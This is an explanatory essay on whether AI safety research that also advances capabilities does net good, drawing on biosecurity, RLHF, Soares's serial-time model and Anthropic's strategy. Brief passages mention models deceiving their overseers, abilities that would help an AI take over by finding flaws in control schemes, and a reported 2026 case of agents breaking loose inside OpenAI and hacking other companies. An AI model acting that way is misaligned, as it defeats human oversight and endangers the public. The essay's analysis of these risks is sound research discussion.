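# Judging whether AI safety research that also advances capabilities is net positive: lessons from biosecurity

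## What it means for safety research to be net positive

AI safety research is work to prevent AI from causing harm. Some of it also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can do more damage, so a project may bring forward the dangers it is meant to reduce. A project is net positive if it prevents more harm than it adds. Researchers disagree about how often safety projects meet that test.

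Training a language model to follow instructions is a standard example. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls a model with no further training a base model. It completes text and does not follow instructions. When researchers at OpenAI asked their base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it replied with more story prompts.

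*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI fixed this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

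The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only text supplied by the user, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

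RLHF made InstructGPT better at doing what its users meant and less likely to make things up. These are safety gains, because such a model is easier to direct and misleads fewer people, but they also made it a much better product. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, RLHF had made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They added that a model that follows instructions well is easier to misuse. In their tests, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size when told to be as biased as possible.

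### Safety, capabilities and dual use

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use "general capabilities" to mean accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. By that standard, InstructGPT was no clear advance. It scored below GPT-3 on several academic tests, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. Such a loss is an alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up or the expense it takes on to make a model safer. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out.

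"Capability" can mean what a system is able to do or what people can get out of it. RLHF can greatly increase what people get out of a model while adding little to its underlying abilities, though the difference hardly matters to a paying customer. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that the two can be separated so clearly. They point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences can amount to making a model generally more intelligent. They use the term "capabilities externality" for a capability gain that is a side effect of safety work.

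RLHF came out of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. In interpretability, another branch of safety work, researchers explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Seeing how a model arrives at an answer may help them catch faults that don't show in its answers, and may also teach them how to build a better model. Much of this work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

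The field is wider than these two branches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides it into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Much of this research overlaps with commercial progress. For example, doubts about reliability and security are now holding back the adoption of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), and Casper and colleagues call progress on these problems "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

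Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. The term usually brings to mind deliberate misuse. But a capabilities externality, the side effect of safety research that also advances capabilities, can cause harm without misuse, because well-meaning developers can build a more powerful system than they know how to control.

Biology is the usual comparison because it has a stark version of the same conflict, and because governments have spent two decades weighing risky experiments against their benefits. An experiment that shows how a virus might spread more easily could help people prepare a vaccine, but it could also help someone make the virus. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Most of it is uncontroversial. The dispute is about work that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by making it more transmissible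 or resistant to treatment. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classifies such work as "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it could seriously harm society.

### The net effect of a project

The net effect of a safety project is the harm that it averts through faster safety progress, minus the harm that it adds through faster capability progress. Both amounts are differences from what would have happened without the project. In symbols:

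net effect = (a × S) − (b × C)

S is the extra safety progress the project causes, and C is the extra capability progress. a is the harm one unit of safety progress averts, and b is the harm one unit of capability progress adds. If all four are greater than zero, the project is net positive only when S/C exceeds b/a.

Safety researchers sometimes defend their work by saying that it advances safety more than capabilities. This claim is only about S/C, the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Suppose a project yields two units of safety progress for each unit of capability progress, but a unit of capability progress does three times as much harm as a unit of safety progress prevents. The project then does net harm, and you can't find this out by measuring the research output.

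The weights can differ this much because safety progress only helps where it is needed, while faster capability progress leaves less time for everything else. In an invented example, a dangerous kind of system will arrive in 36 months, and people can handle it safely only if they have solved two problems by then. Separate teams are working on the problems. Problem A will take 30 months and problem B will take 35. A new project would save four months of work on one of the problems, but as a side effect, the system would arrive two months sooner.

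| | A solved | B solved | System arrives | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No project | month 30 | month 35 | month 36 | ready, one month to spare |
| Project speeds up A | month 26 | month 35 | month 34 | B is one month late |
| Project speeds up B | month 30 | month 31 | month 34 | ready, three months to spare |

Whether the project speeds up A or B, it gains four months on a safety problem and loses two months of warning. Speeding up A is still harmful, because A would have been ready anyway and the team working on B needed those two months. Real research has no such timetable, and people who think safety work comes in many small, interchangeable pieces will find the case artificial. They would give a and b closer values, so gaining two months of safety progress for each month of warning lost would look worthwhile.

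Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and try to improve the ratio between them. For cautious researchers, they suggest a stricter rule of avoiding capability gains as far as possible. This keeps C in the formula near zero, so researchers don't need to know b. That helps because even the sign of b is debatable. The textbook summary *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models that become better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable, but may also become better at deceiving people. If the first effect were larger, b would be negative and the externality would be beneficial.

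The formula also leaves out the ordinary benefits of better AI, such as time saved or illnesses treated. Someone who wants to count them can subtract them from b.

S and C are both measured against what would have happened without the project. If another group would have found the same capability gain three months later, the project brought it forward by only three months. When OpenAI developed InstructGPT, other researchers were already training language models to follow instructions, using collections of academic language tasks called FLAN and T0, although OpenAI's contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of models trained on either. Some of the gain in usefulness would therefore probably have happened anyway. A researcher who discounts the capability gain for this reason also has to discount the safety gain, because another group that found the method would have found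 its safety benefit too. In that case, the original project did little good and little harm.

### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name "differential technological development" for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be completely effective, but that people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biology, that meant speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

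In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) treat the idea as a matter of when technologies in a whole set arrive relative to one another, and name synthetic biology and AI as promising areas to apply it. They note that it is useful in practice only where someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

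The weak point of differential technological development is that it requires predicting which technologies will be protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that well-informed people often cannot agree on this. A country with a missile shield, for example, may be readier to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early, because he thought it would reduce other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call it protective. He does not reject differential development outright, but asks for regular reassessment by independent people with different views. That seems right for AI safety too, because people mostly call work "safety research" based on what the researchers intended.

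Bostrom also held that advances that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them. The invented timetable is a reason to be careful with that rule, because in it safety gained more than capability did and people still ended up unprepared. A funder who follows Bostrom can pick the better of two projects when both do net harm.

### Four decisions

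A piece of research involves at least four choices: whether to do the work, how to do it, whom to tell, and whether to use it in a product. People often argue about these as though they were a single choice, but each has its own S and C.

OpenAI made separate decisions about whether to do the InstructGPT research, how to do it, when to deploy the results and what to publish. It chose to do the work as part of its alignment programme. The researchers started from GPT-3, which already existed, so the study did not require a larger model than the company had. They also let InstructGPT follow harmful instructions during the study and left training it to refuse them for later. OpenAI gave customers an early version, trained only on examples written by contractors, in January 2021. It made InstructGPT the default in January 2022, the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product,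 and published the paper in March. Even then, the version that customers used came from a slightly different method, which the company had not yet published.

Someone could approve of running an experiment but object to publishing it. An experiment kept inside one company doesn't directly help its competitors or safety researchers elsewhere, whereas publication reaches both. Options in between include managed access, in which only vetted people receive the sensitive details. The U.S. Government similarly sets different duties for proposing, conducting and publishing risky biology research.

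Using safety research in a product brings in customers and revenue, which give the company a reason to build the next model sooner. It can also create false confidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work will make systems seem safer than they are, leading companies to release them earlier. They reply that many companies had no serious safety effort to be falsely reassured by, but they accept that the field should watch for the problem in future. The way a company releases a model also matters. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a company that keeps the model on its own computers and sells access can forbid some uses, watch for abuse and cut off offenders. They add that this reduces transparency and gives the company more power.

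The order of the decisions matters because some are hard to reverse. A lab that withholds a result can still publish it later. Once it has published, keeping the method out of its own products does little to limit the method's use, since any competitor that has read the paper can build it into a product.

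## The case that capability gains usually outweigh the safety benefit

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on alignment long before today's language models existed. He thinks safety research that also advances capabilities usually does more harm than good, even when it advances safety more than capabilities. He argues that some of the work of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of thinking, has to happen in sequence, so adding researchers can't speed it up much. In his view, research that brings AGI closer leaves less time for that work.

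Soares put numbers on an existing argument. The forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* traces it to an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether slower economic growth would help, and links to an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject it.

### A thousand person-years

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thinks 1,800 people over ten years would be more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The other 100 person-years are four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people could work on these in parallel, but adding more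 people wouldn't finish any of them sooner.

Alignment therefore takes at least 25 years, however many people work on it. Suppose that AGI is 26 years away, and that a project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but makes AGI arrive two years sooner. The project has done 90% of the research and shortened the available time by less than 8%. Soares still calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence", because AGI now arrives in year 24, when all four long pieces are a year from completion.

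Soares says he has heard researchers defend their work as producing two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. Under his assumptions, a ratio of ten to one would be no better, because the alignment work that can be done in parallel would be ready in time anyway, and finishing it early averts no harm.

The result depends on the serial work finishing last. It doesn't depend on there being a lot of serial work, which makes up only a tenth of the total. If T is the number of years until AGI, L the years that the serial work takes and P the years that the parallel work takes, people are ready in time only if:

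T ≥ the larger of L and P

As long as the serial work takes longer than the parallel work, speeding up the parallel work achieves nothing, and shortening the time until AGI can be fatal. Soares's figures put the serial work at 25 years and the parallel work at 5 to 10. But the second figure depends on how many people do the work. With fewer than 36 people doing it well, the parallel work would take more than 25 years and finish after the serial work. At the efficiency Soares calls realistic, a field would need 720 people to have 36 doing it well. In a smaller field, a project that sped up the parallel work could be worth some lost time.

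The example also assumes that AGI arrives just after the deadline. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no damage, and if it were 15 years away, the serial work would be late regardless. The argument depends less on when AGI arrives if the length of the serial work is uncertain. Suppose the work could take anything from 0 to 50 years, with every length equally likely. Each year lost then lowers the chance of finishing before AGI by two percentage points, whether AGI is 15 or 40 years away. A project that brings AGI forward by two months lowers that chance by a third of a percentage point, and if it speeds up only the parallel work, it does nothing to offset the loss.

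### Why more researchers might not help

Soares considers the study of how existing systems behave mostly parallel, because many people can make observations at once. He thinks the serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation. He compares it to Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic ideas. He also thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts that only a new generation trained on them can see past. A field that needs three such rounds won't complete them in five years, however important it has become, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

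This is his answer to people who want to build more capable systems first and study them afterwards. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a version of their argument, that safety work probably goes better just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close as they can, then stop and do it. Soares doubts they could stop for long, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, labs publish their insights, computer security is poor, and excited people talk themselves into carrying on. Events in 2026 lend some support to the point about security. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Even if developers did stop and the best scientists of the day rushed to help, Soares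 thinks they would contribute many researcher-years of work but have few calendar years to do it in.

He makes an exception for agent foundations, the abstract theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act. It too might advance capabilities, but he considers it much more serial than most alignment work. Its researchers also aren't publishing record-breaking machine-learning results, and mainstream researchers would be slower to notice a leaked insight. He adds that unusual research is less likely to shorten timelines but could shorten them by more, because nobody else is about to have the same idea. He asks both mainstream and unconventional researchers to be careful about what they publish. He still supports alignment research, which he calls humanity's biggest hope.

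*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, reaches a similar conclusion without the serial model. It argues that anyone who thinks unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe should regard faster public progress towards it as obviously bad. Conjecture accepts that circumstances might require faster progress, but wants much stronger evidence than people usually offer.

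### Closing interpretability research

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares applied the same reasoning to interpretability, which he considers some of the best work that many people can do in small steps. This work can largely be done in parallel, but it still has to be done, and there is no objection to it as long as it doesn't reduce the time left for other safety work. He guesses that researchers aren't yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if the field succeeds on the scale that safety requires, he expects researchers to find such insights before they have learned enough to prevent disaster.

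He wants researchers to stop publishing before that point and instead share results freely within a network that spans several organisations. Members of the network would commit not to use their understanding to push the capabilities frontier.

He concedes that keeping research closed slows it down and would hinder the growth of a field he thinks needs to grow. He also concedes that open publication could in principle bring AGI closer and still improve the odds of surviving it, although he suspects it doesn't in practice. He thinks campaigners for secrecy should worry about direct capabilities research long before they worry about interpretability. He leaves the choice to the researchers and says he has no good solution.

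One commenter argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a theory, one big insight that a small group could find and keep to itself. But useful software, such as the neural network toolkit PyTorch, improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. This commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their own models. Another worried that if cautious researchers hold back, the fastest progress may come from people who like to share and who assume that capable AI will turn out aligned anyway.

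### The request to stop

In *Request* (26 May 2023), Soares asked people to stop advancing the capabilities frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He thinks people must build AGI eventually, so he wasn't asking them to stop forever. He exempted alignment researchers who advance capabilities as an unwelcome side effect, though he said some of them make trade-offs he wouldn't.

A commenter objected that the exemption meant the request applied to nobody, since any capabilities researcher who read it could claim to be covered. Soares had already accepted that some would rationalise their work this way, but said that plenty of people advance the frontier openly and on purpose. Other commenters asked what the request could achieve given that China exists, or said that delay prolongs misery that powerful technology could relieve. When one person suggested that safety organisations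 hire people to keep them out of capabilities work, another replied that this would tempt people into it.

One commenter objected that the altruistic goal is to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and that it would be selfish to gain a few months of life now at the risk of losing everything later. But a favorable ratio of alignment progress to capability progress isn't enough if the alignment research that must be done in sequence is still unfinished when dangerous capabilities arrive.

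The other argument is harder for Soares to dismiss, because it starts from the premise that time is scarce. A safety project might produce clear evidence of danger that leads regulators to slow AI development. The commenter supposed that the chance of this was 20% and that the project would always use up one month. It would then gain time on average if the resulting delay was longer than five months. As a real example, the commenter gave ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. Its work on GPT-4 may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that sets a language model to pursue goals on its own. The commenter thought that this made no more than a few weeks' difference, because others were already building similar things, and that the benefits of the tests seemed strong. Nobody measured the lost time or the benefits, but the argument shows that safety research can add serial time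 as well as use it up.

### Replies to the serial-time model

Soares calls his figures a toy model of a more complex picture. Several people who commented on *A note about differential technological development* doubted that the serial share is so important. One pointed out that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering is easier to divide among many people, as rapid progress in wartime shows. A defender answered that alignment isn't engineering yet, because nobody knows what doing it would involve even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers can help once someone has invented a framework.

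Another commenter, however, suggested that a "craft" of alignment, without rigorous foundations, might be good enough for systems up to some level of ability, in which case the serial work could be short. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", which suggests that craft has made some progress. He is still very worried about future models, so his judgement doesn't settle whether craft will keep working.

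AI might also do the serial work. In the commenter's account, people would use today's aligned systems to learn how to align slightly more capable ones before anyone builds those, and repeat this at each step. Anthropic has explored the idea in a piece on "Automated Alignment Researchers", reprinted in the online zine Fred Talks (2026). But according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extra researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the research into different useful tasks. A million copies of an AI might therefore finish a 25-year piece of serial work no sooner than one copy. An AI that thinks ten times faster than a person could shorten it, at least if the work consists of thinking rather than waiting for experiments. However, the same AI could also speed up capabilities research, which is one reason people disagree about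 training models for safety research.

A third reply is that some safety work can't begin until capable models exist. One commenter said that small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits learn features that people can't interpret, while the features of deep networks trained on a large collection of photographs mostly make sense. The commenter added that parts of interpretability may be serial, such as working out how to interpret transformers, the design behind language models.

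Suppose a piece of serial research can start only once a certain model exists. If a project brings both that model and AGI forward by two years, the time available for the research stays the same. Capabilities work harms this research if it shortens the interval between the first model worth studying and the first one that people can't control, but not if it brings both forward equally. Bringing both forward would still leave less time for theoretical work that needs no model, which is the work Soares cares about most.

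Building AGI may also require some work that has to be done in sequence. If so, safety researchers who contribute only to capabilities work that can be done in parallel hardly bring AGI closer. The commenter who raised this expected Soares to reply that AGI needs few new insights, if any. Soares's case therefore relies on the claim that alignment has to wait for new ideas while capabilities research doesn't. He supports this with his reading of the history of science and his view of how little anyone understands about minds. Those are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they are not enough to show that most safety projects with capability effects do net harm.

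### From restraint to a treaty

When Soares published the model, he already expected less time than it needs. In a footnote to *A note about differential technological development*, he says there would be decades left only if AGI took longer than his median forecast. In *The Problem*, Soares and other MIRI writers (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. By October 2026, Soares thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

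If the serial work takes 25 years and AGI is less than ten years away, the work will be at least 15 years late. Losing another two months to one safety project then hardly matters, unless the serial work turns out to take much less time. On these forecasts, the model is a strong argument for stopping AI development altogether but a weak one against any single project.

MIRI now argues that the United States and China should lead a global halt, potentially for decades, until developers can proceed safely. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone,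 and they admit that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist.

Capability gains from safety research would still matter during such a halt, because better algorithms get more from the same computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. They define this research by what it does, so the prohibition could cover an alignment project that advanced capabilities enough, whatever the researchers intended.

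## The case that most such research is worth doing

Even if losing time is as harmful as Soares thinks, a single project may lose very little of it. Frontier labs already spend heavily on making their models more capable, so a safety researcher who finds an improvement adds little to what the labs would have achieved anyway. Defenders of safety research that advances capabilities also argue that some safety problems appear only in capable models, that developers readily adopt safety methods that improve their products, and that a rule against all capability gains would exclude most realistic approaches.

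### Crowded and neglected research

One alignment researcher, who did early work on training models from human feedback, guesses that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about capability gains, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. The researcher expects that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because they would get in each other's way and progress depends so much on computing power. Safety researchers should have a smaller effect, since they aren't trying to speed up progress.

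If dangerous AI is ten years away, 1% faster progress brings it forward by about five weeks. In the version of Soares's model where the serial work could take anything from 0 to 50 years, losing five weeks lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 0.2 percentage points. If the 1% guess were ten times too low, the loss would still be only about two points. Soares could still object that parallel work does nothing to offset the loss, but that objection is mainly about whether the research is useful rather than about its side effects.

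The benefit, by contrast, may be large because the safety field is small. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a training programme for safety researchers produces 1,000 graduates, half of whom go into safety and half into capabilities. Capabilities research gains 5% more people and safety research gains 50%. The programme would do net harm only if the 5% increase in capabilities researchers did more damage than the 50% increase in safety researchers prevented.

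*A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs* defends such research. Its author is probably Caspar Oesterheld, who has published a dataset of decision-theory questions like one the author describes working on. The author wants to make language models better at philosophy and other conceptual reasoning so that they can help with alignment research. The author thinks the opportunity cost of work that overlaps with what the labs do (the good people could do with their time instead) is usually a better reason to avoid it than its contribution to capabilities.

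AI labs already work hard on general abilities such as coding and AI research, so an outsider can barely improve these, whether by accident or on purpose. An accidental improvement therefore does little harm, which keeps C small in the formula for net effect, and trying to make one is mostly a waste of time. Labs put less effort into reasoning about questions with no checkable answer, such as what an AI should value. A small team could make a real difference there, which makes S large.

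A critic questioned how the labs could have already found all the easy improvements if conceptual reasoning is easy to improve and overlaps with the reasoning that AI research requires. The author replied that two skills can have a lot in common while the part a model lacks belongs to only one of them. For example, one of the few living speakers of Ainu could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu but could hardly improve its ability to debate ethics in English, even though the two skills overlap heavily.

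The analogy works for a dataset on a narrow subject, but less well for a new technique, which other people can apply to other subjects. The critic's example is the instruction "let's think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers from a model and helped inspire models trained to reason at length. The author accepts that techniques tend to generalise and prefers to build datasets, partly for that reason and partly because other researchers would soon discover any generally useful technique. This seems a sensible way to choose projects, but it means the argument from crowding applies much better to some safety research than to the rest.

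The history of OpenAI and Anthropic is some evidence against the claim that safety researchers have little effect on capabilities. Both companies have close ties to the safety community and have made a large share of AI progress. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes how members of its future founding team worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, and then led the training of GPT-3. The researcher who made the 1% estimate agrees that GPT-3 probably sped up progress, but points out that it was a deliberate capabilities project by people who cared about safety. Another reply is that few people took AGI seriously at the time, so those who did had unusual influence, whereas one more such person makes less difference now that the whole industry is pursuing it.

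The argument from crowding also reverses when labs are not trying to develop the dangerous ability. The main concern in the opportunity-cost post is abilities that would help an AI take over but have little commercial use, such as finding flaws in the schemes people use to control it. Nobody else is working on these abilities, so a small safety project could advance them a lot. Such a project is closer to a biology experiment that creates a pathogen nobody else was about to make.

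### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

In 2023 Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on the most capable models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right, and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself using a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how well methods work as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if future models are very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

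The company divides its research into three types:

- **Capabilities** research makes models better at tasks in general. It supplies the models that the safety researchers study and use, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish it.
- **Alignment capabilities** research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF and Constitutional AI are examples, and many of these methods are commercially valuable.
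- **Alignment science** tests whether models really are aligned and whether today's training methods will work on stronger ones. It includes much of interpretability, as well as red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave.

Anthropic's capabilities research is meant to improve models, so those gains aren't a side effect. The company's case for frontier work therefore has to justify much more than an occasional accidental improvement. The argument that one more contributor makes little difference in a crowded field gives that case little support, because Anthropic trains some of the best models in the world.

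Anthropic wants to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but fears that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It doesn't know how hard alignment is, so it plans for three possibilities. If alignment is easy, the company's work mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. If it is hard but solvable, the company hopes to find and spread safe training methods. If it is practically impossible, the company's job is to prove that safety techniques don't work and to "sound the alarm" so that others can stop dangerous AI from being built.

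Frontier work is easiest to justify when alignment is hard but solvable. If alignment is practically impossible, all the capability progress along the way is harmful, and the work is worthwhile only if its warnings persuade people to stop. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) describes Anthropic's June proposal for a global system to suspend frontier development temporarily, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Few observers expected anyone to meet that condition soon, so a warning might go unheeded even if the evidence behind it were good.

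The researcher who made the 1% estimate is relaxed about accidental capability gains but doesn't accept the case for building stronger models in order to study them sooner. The researcher argues that much of the apparent value of early access comes from easy discoveries that would be just as easy to make later. Meanwhile, safety researchers could do the work that current models allow, design experiments that reveal problems earlier, and prepare for the next models. The researcher calls the question complicated and this conclusion a best guess. The conclusion fits the earlier point that researchers gain no time if a model worth studying and AGI both arrive equally early.

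Anthropic has a better argument for building frontier models if other companies will build them regardless. It can then study dangerous systems at about the time they appear, and it has the staff and experience to put new safety methods into a working product quickly. But this helps only if the company holds back when its safety methods fall short. In 2023 it said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards.

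The company still defends its record on those grounds. In September 2026 a departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic's reply that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Yet Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. More than three years of frontier safety research had not produced the plan that was most needed, although we can't tell from that alone whether the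 research was a mistake or the problem is very hard.

### Methods that developers adopt unasked

A safety method prevents harm only if developers use it. Suppose ten developers pose equal risks. If a method removes 80% of a developer's risk but is so expensive that only one developer adopts it, the total risk falls by 8%. A method that removes 30% of a developer's risk and also makes the product more capable, so that all ten adopt it, reduces the total by 30%.

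Some alignment researchers say a safety method has a "negative alignment tax" when it also makes the system perform better, so the developer has no reason to leave it out. Their main example is RLHF, which the leading labs all adopted because it made their models more useful. They think the enormous sums invested in AI make more capable systems practically inevitable, so safety methods should work with commercial incentives. The best imaginable discovery would be a method that removed the danger and improved performance so much that no developer could compete without it.

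The objection is that safety methods could make AI systems more useful on average while the most important one makes them less useful. Suppose a safe system needs ten methods. Nine each make it 5% more useful, and the tenth, which stops it from deceiving the people who oversee it, makes it 20% less useful. If these effects add up, a system with all ten methods is 25% more useful than a system with none, so the average alignment tax is negative. But a developer under competitive pressure will leave out the tenth method, because a system with only the first nine is 45% more useful than a system with none.

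We have some reason to expect the hardest problems to look like the tenth method. Customers complain when a model ignores their instructions, so developers profit from fixing that, but customers can't complain about a deception they haven't noticed. Even within RLHF, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, while teaching it to refuse dangerous requests makes it less useful to some customers. RLHF's popularity therefore doesn't show that developers would teach models to refuse dangerous requests for the commercial value of doing so.

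Wide adoption can also change how much risk developers take. Suppose a company will release any system with less than a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. A new safety method halves the risk at every level of capability, so the company releases a more powerful system that brings the risk back up to just under 5%. Its customers get a better product, but everyone else is in as much danger as before. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of a safety gain, or even leave the risk higher than it was.

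Capability advances may also lead a developer to put more into safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats a developer as choosing between safety and usefulness. If each further increase in capability is worth less to the developer than the one before, a more capable developer will give up more usefulness for safety. Redwood Research notes that the effect is weaker in practice, because advances reach other companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. If rivals soon catch up, the developer has little lead to give up for safety.

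So the adoption argument is good for problems that annoy customers but weak for those they can't see. A project that makes a product safer and better may be well worth doing, but its commercial success is poor evidence that it helps with the dangers that worry Soares.

### The cost of caution

Unreliability holds back the use of AI, so anyone who makes real systems more robust or more honest will also make them more valuable. Researchers who refuse to do anything that might help capabilities would therefore have to avoid this work. The researcher behind the 1% estimate argues that avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for small delays, and that the loss would far outweigh the benefit.

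The disagreement can be expressed with the net-effect formula, where a is the harm that a unit of safety progress prevents and b is the harm that a unit of capability progress does. Suppose one project yields one unit of safety progress and no capability progress, while another takes the same labour and yields ten units of safety progress and one of capability progress. Their net effects are a and 10a − b, so the second is better unless b is more than nine times a. For work that Soares considers parallel, a may be close to zero, so he could accept this arithmetic and still prefer the cautious project. The researcher complains that people who stress capability externalities rarely offer even a rough calculation to support such a high ratio.

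Those who favour strict caution object to relying on rough calculations, because researchers work under competitive pressure and want to believe their projects are good, so they will tend to underestimate b. A simple rule against measurable capability gains may lead to better decisions than case-by-case estimates, even if it sometimes excludes a good project.

They also think the rule excludes less than its opponents fear. Research on how to detect unusual inputs or find faults that someone has hidden in a model has little effect on general ability. A goal that mixes safety and capabilities can sometimes be split up. Truthfulness, for example, combines having accurate beliefs, expressing the right amount of confidence in them, and reporting them honestly. Only accuracy is plainly a general capability, so a cautious researcher can work on the other two.

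Much of this dispute comes from the two meanings of "capability". The strict rule leaves plenty of useful research if the word means general intelligence, but it forbids nearly all safety work that succeeds in practice if the word means anything that makes AI more valuable to customers. The case against caution is convincing for the broader meaning and much less so for the narrower one.

The delay from forgoing such research is not always small. Critics say that the InstructGPT research brought forward ChatGPT, which drew Google and billions of dollars into the AI race. One researcher who opposes strict caution puts more of the blame on how OpenAI released ChatGPT, because Anthropic had already trained a similar assistant and used it for research without creating much excitement. On that view, caution matters more when companies decide what to release than when researchers decide what to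 study.

### Who benefits from these arguments

People who work at frontier labs have personal reasons to believe that their research is worth doing. Conjecture argues that because capabilities work attracts far more money than alignment, people put much more effort into finding arguments for it than against it. It wants any claim that alignment requires capability progress to meet a higher standard of proof. That is fair, but a convenient argument can still be right. Outsiders can check the arithmetic about crowding, but they have a harder time checking a lab's judgement that the world needs it to build frontier models, so Conjecture's warning matters most for that judgement.

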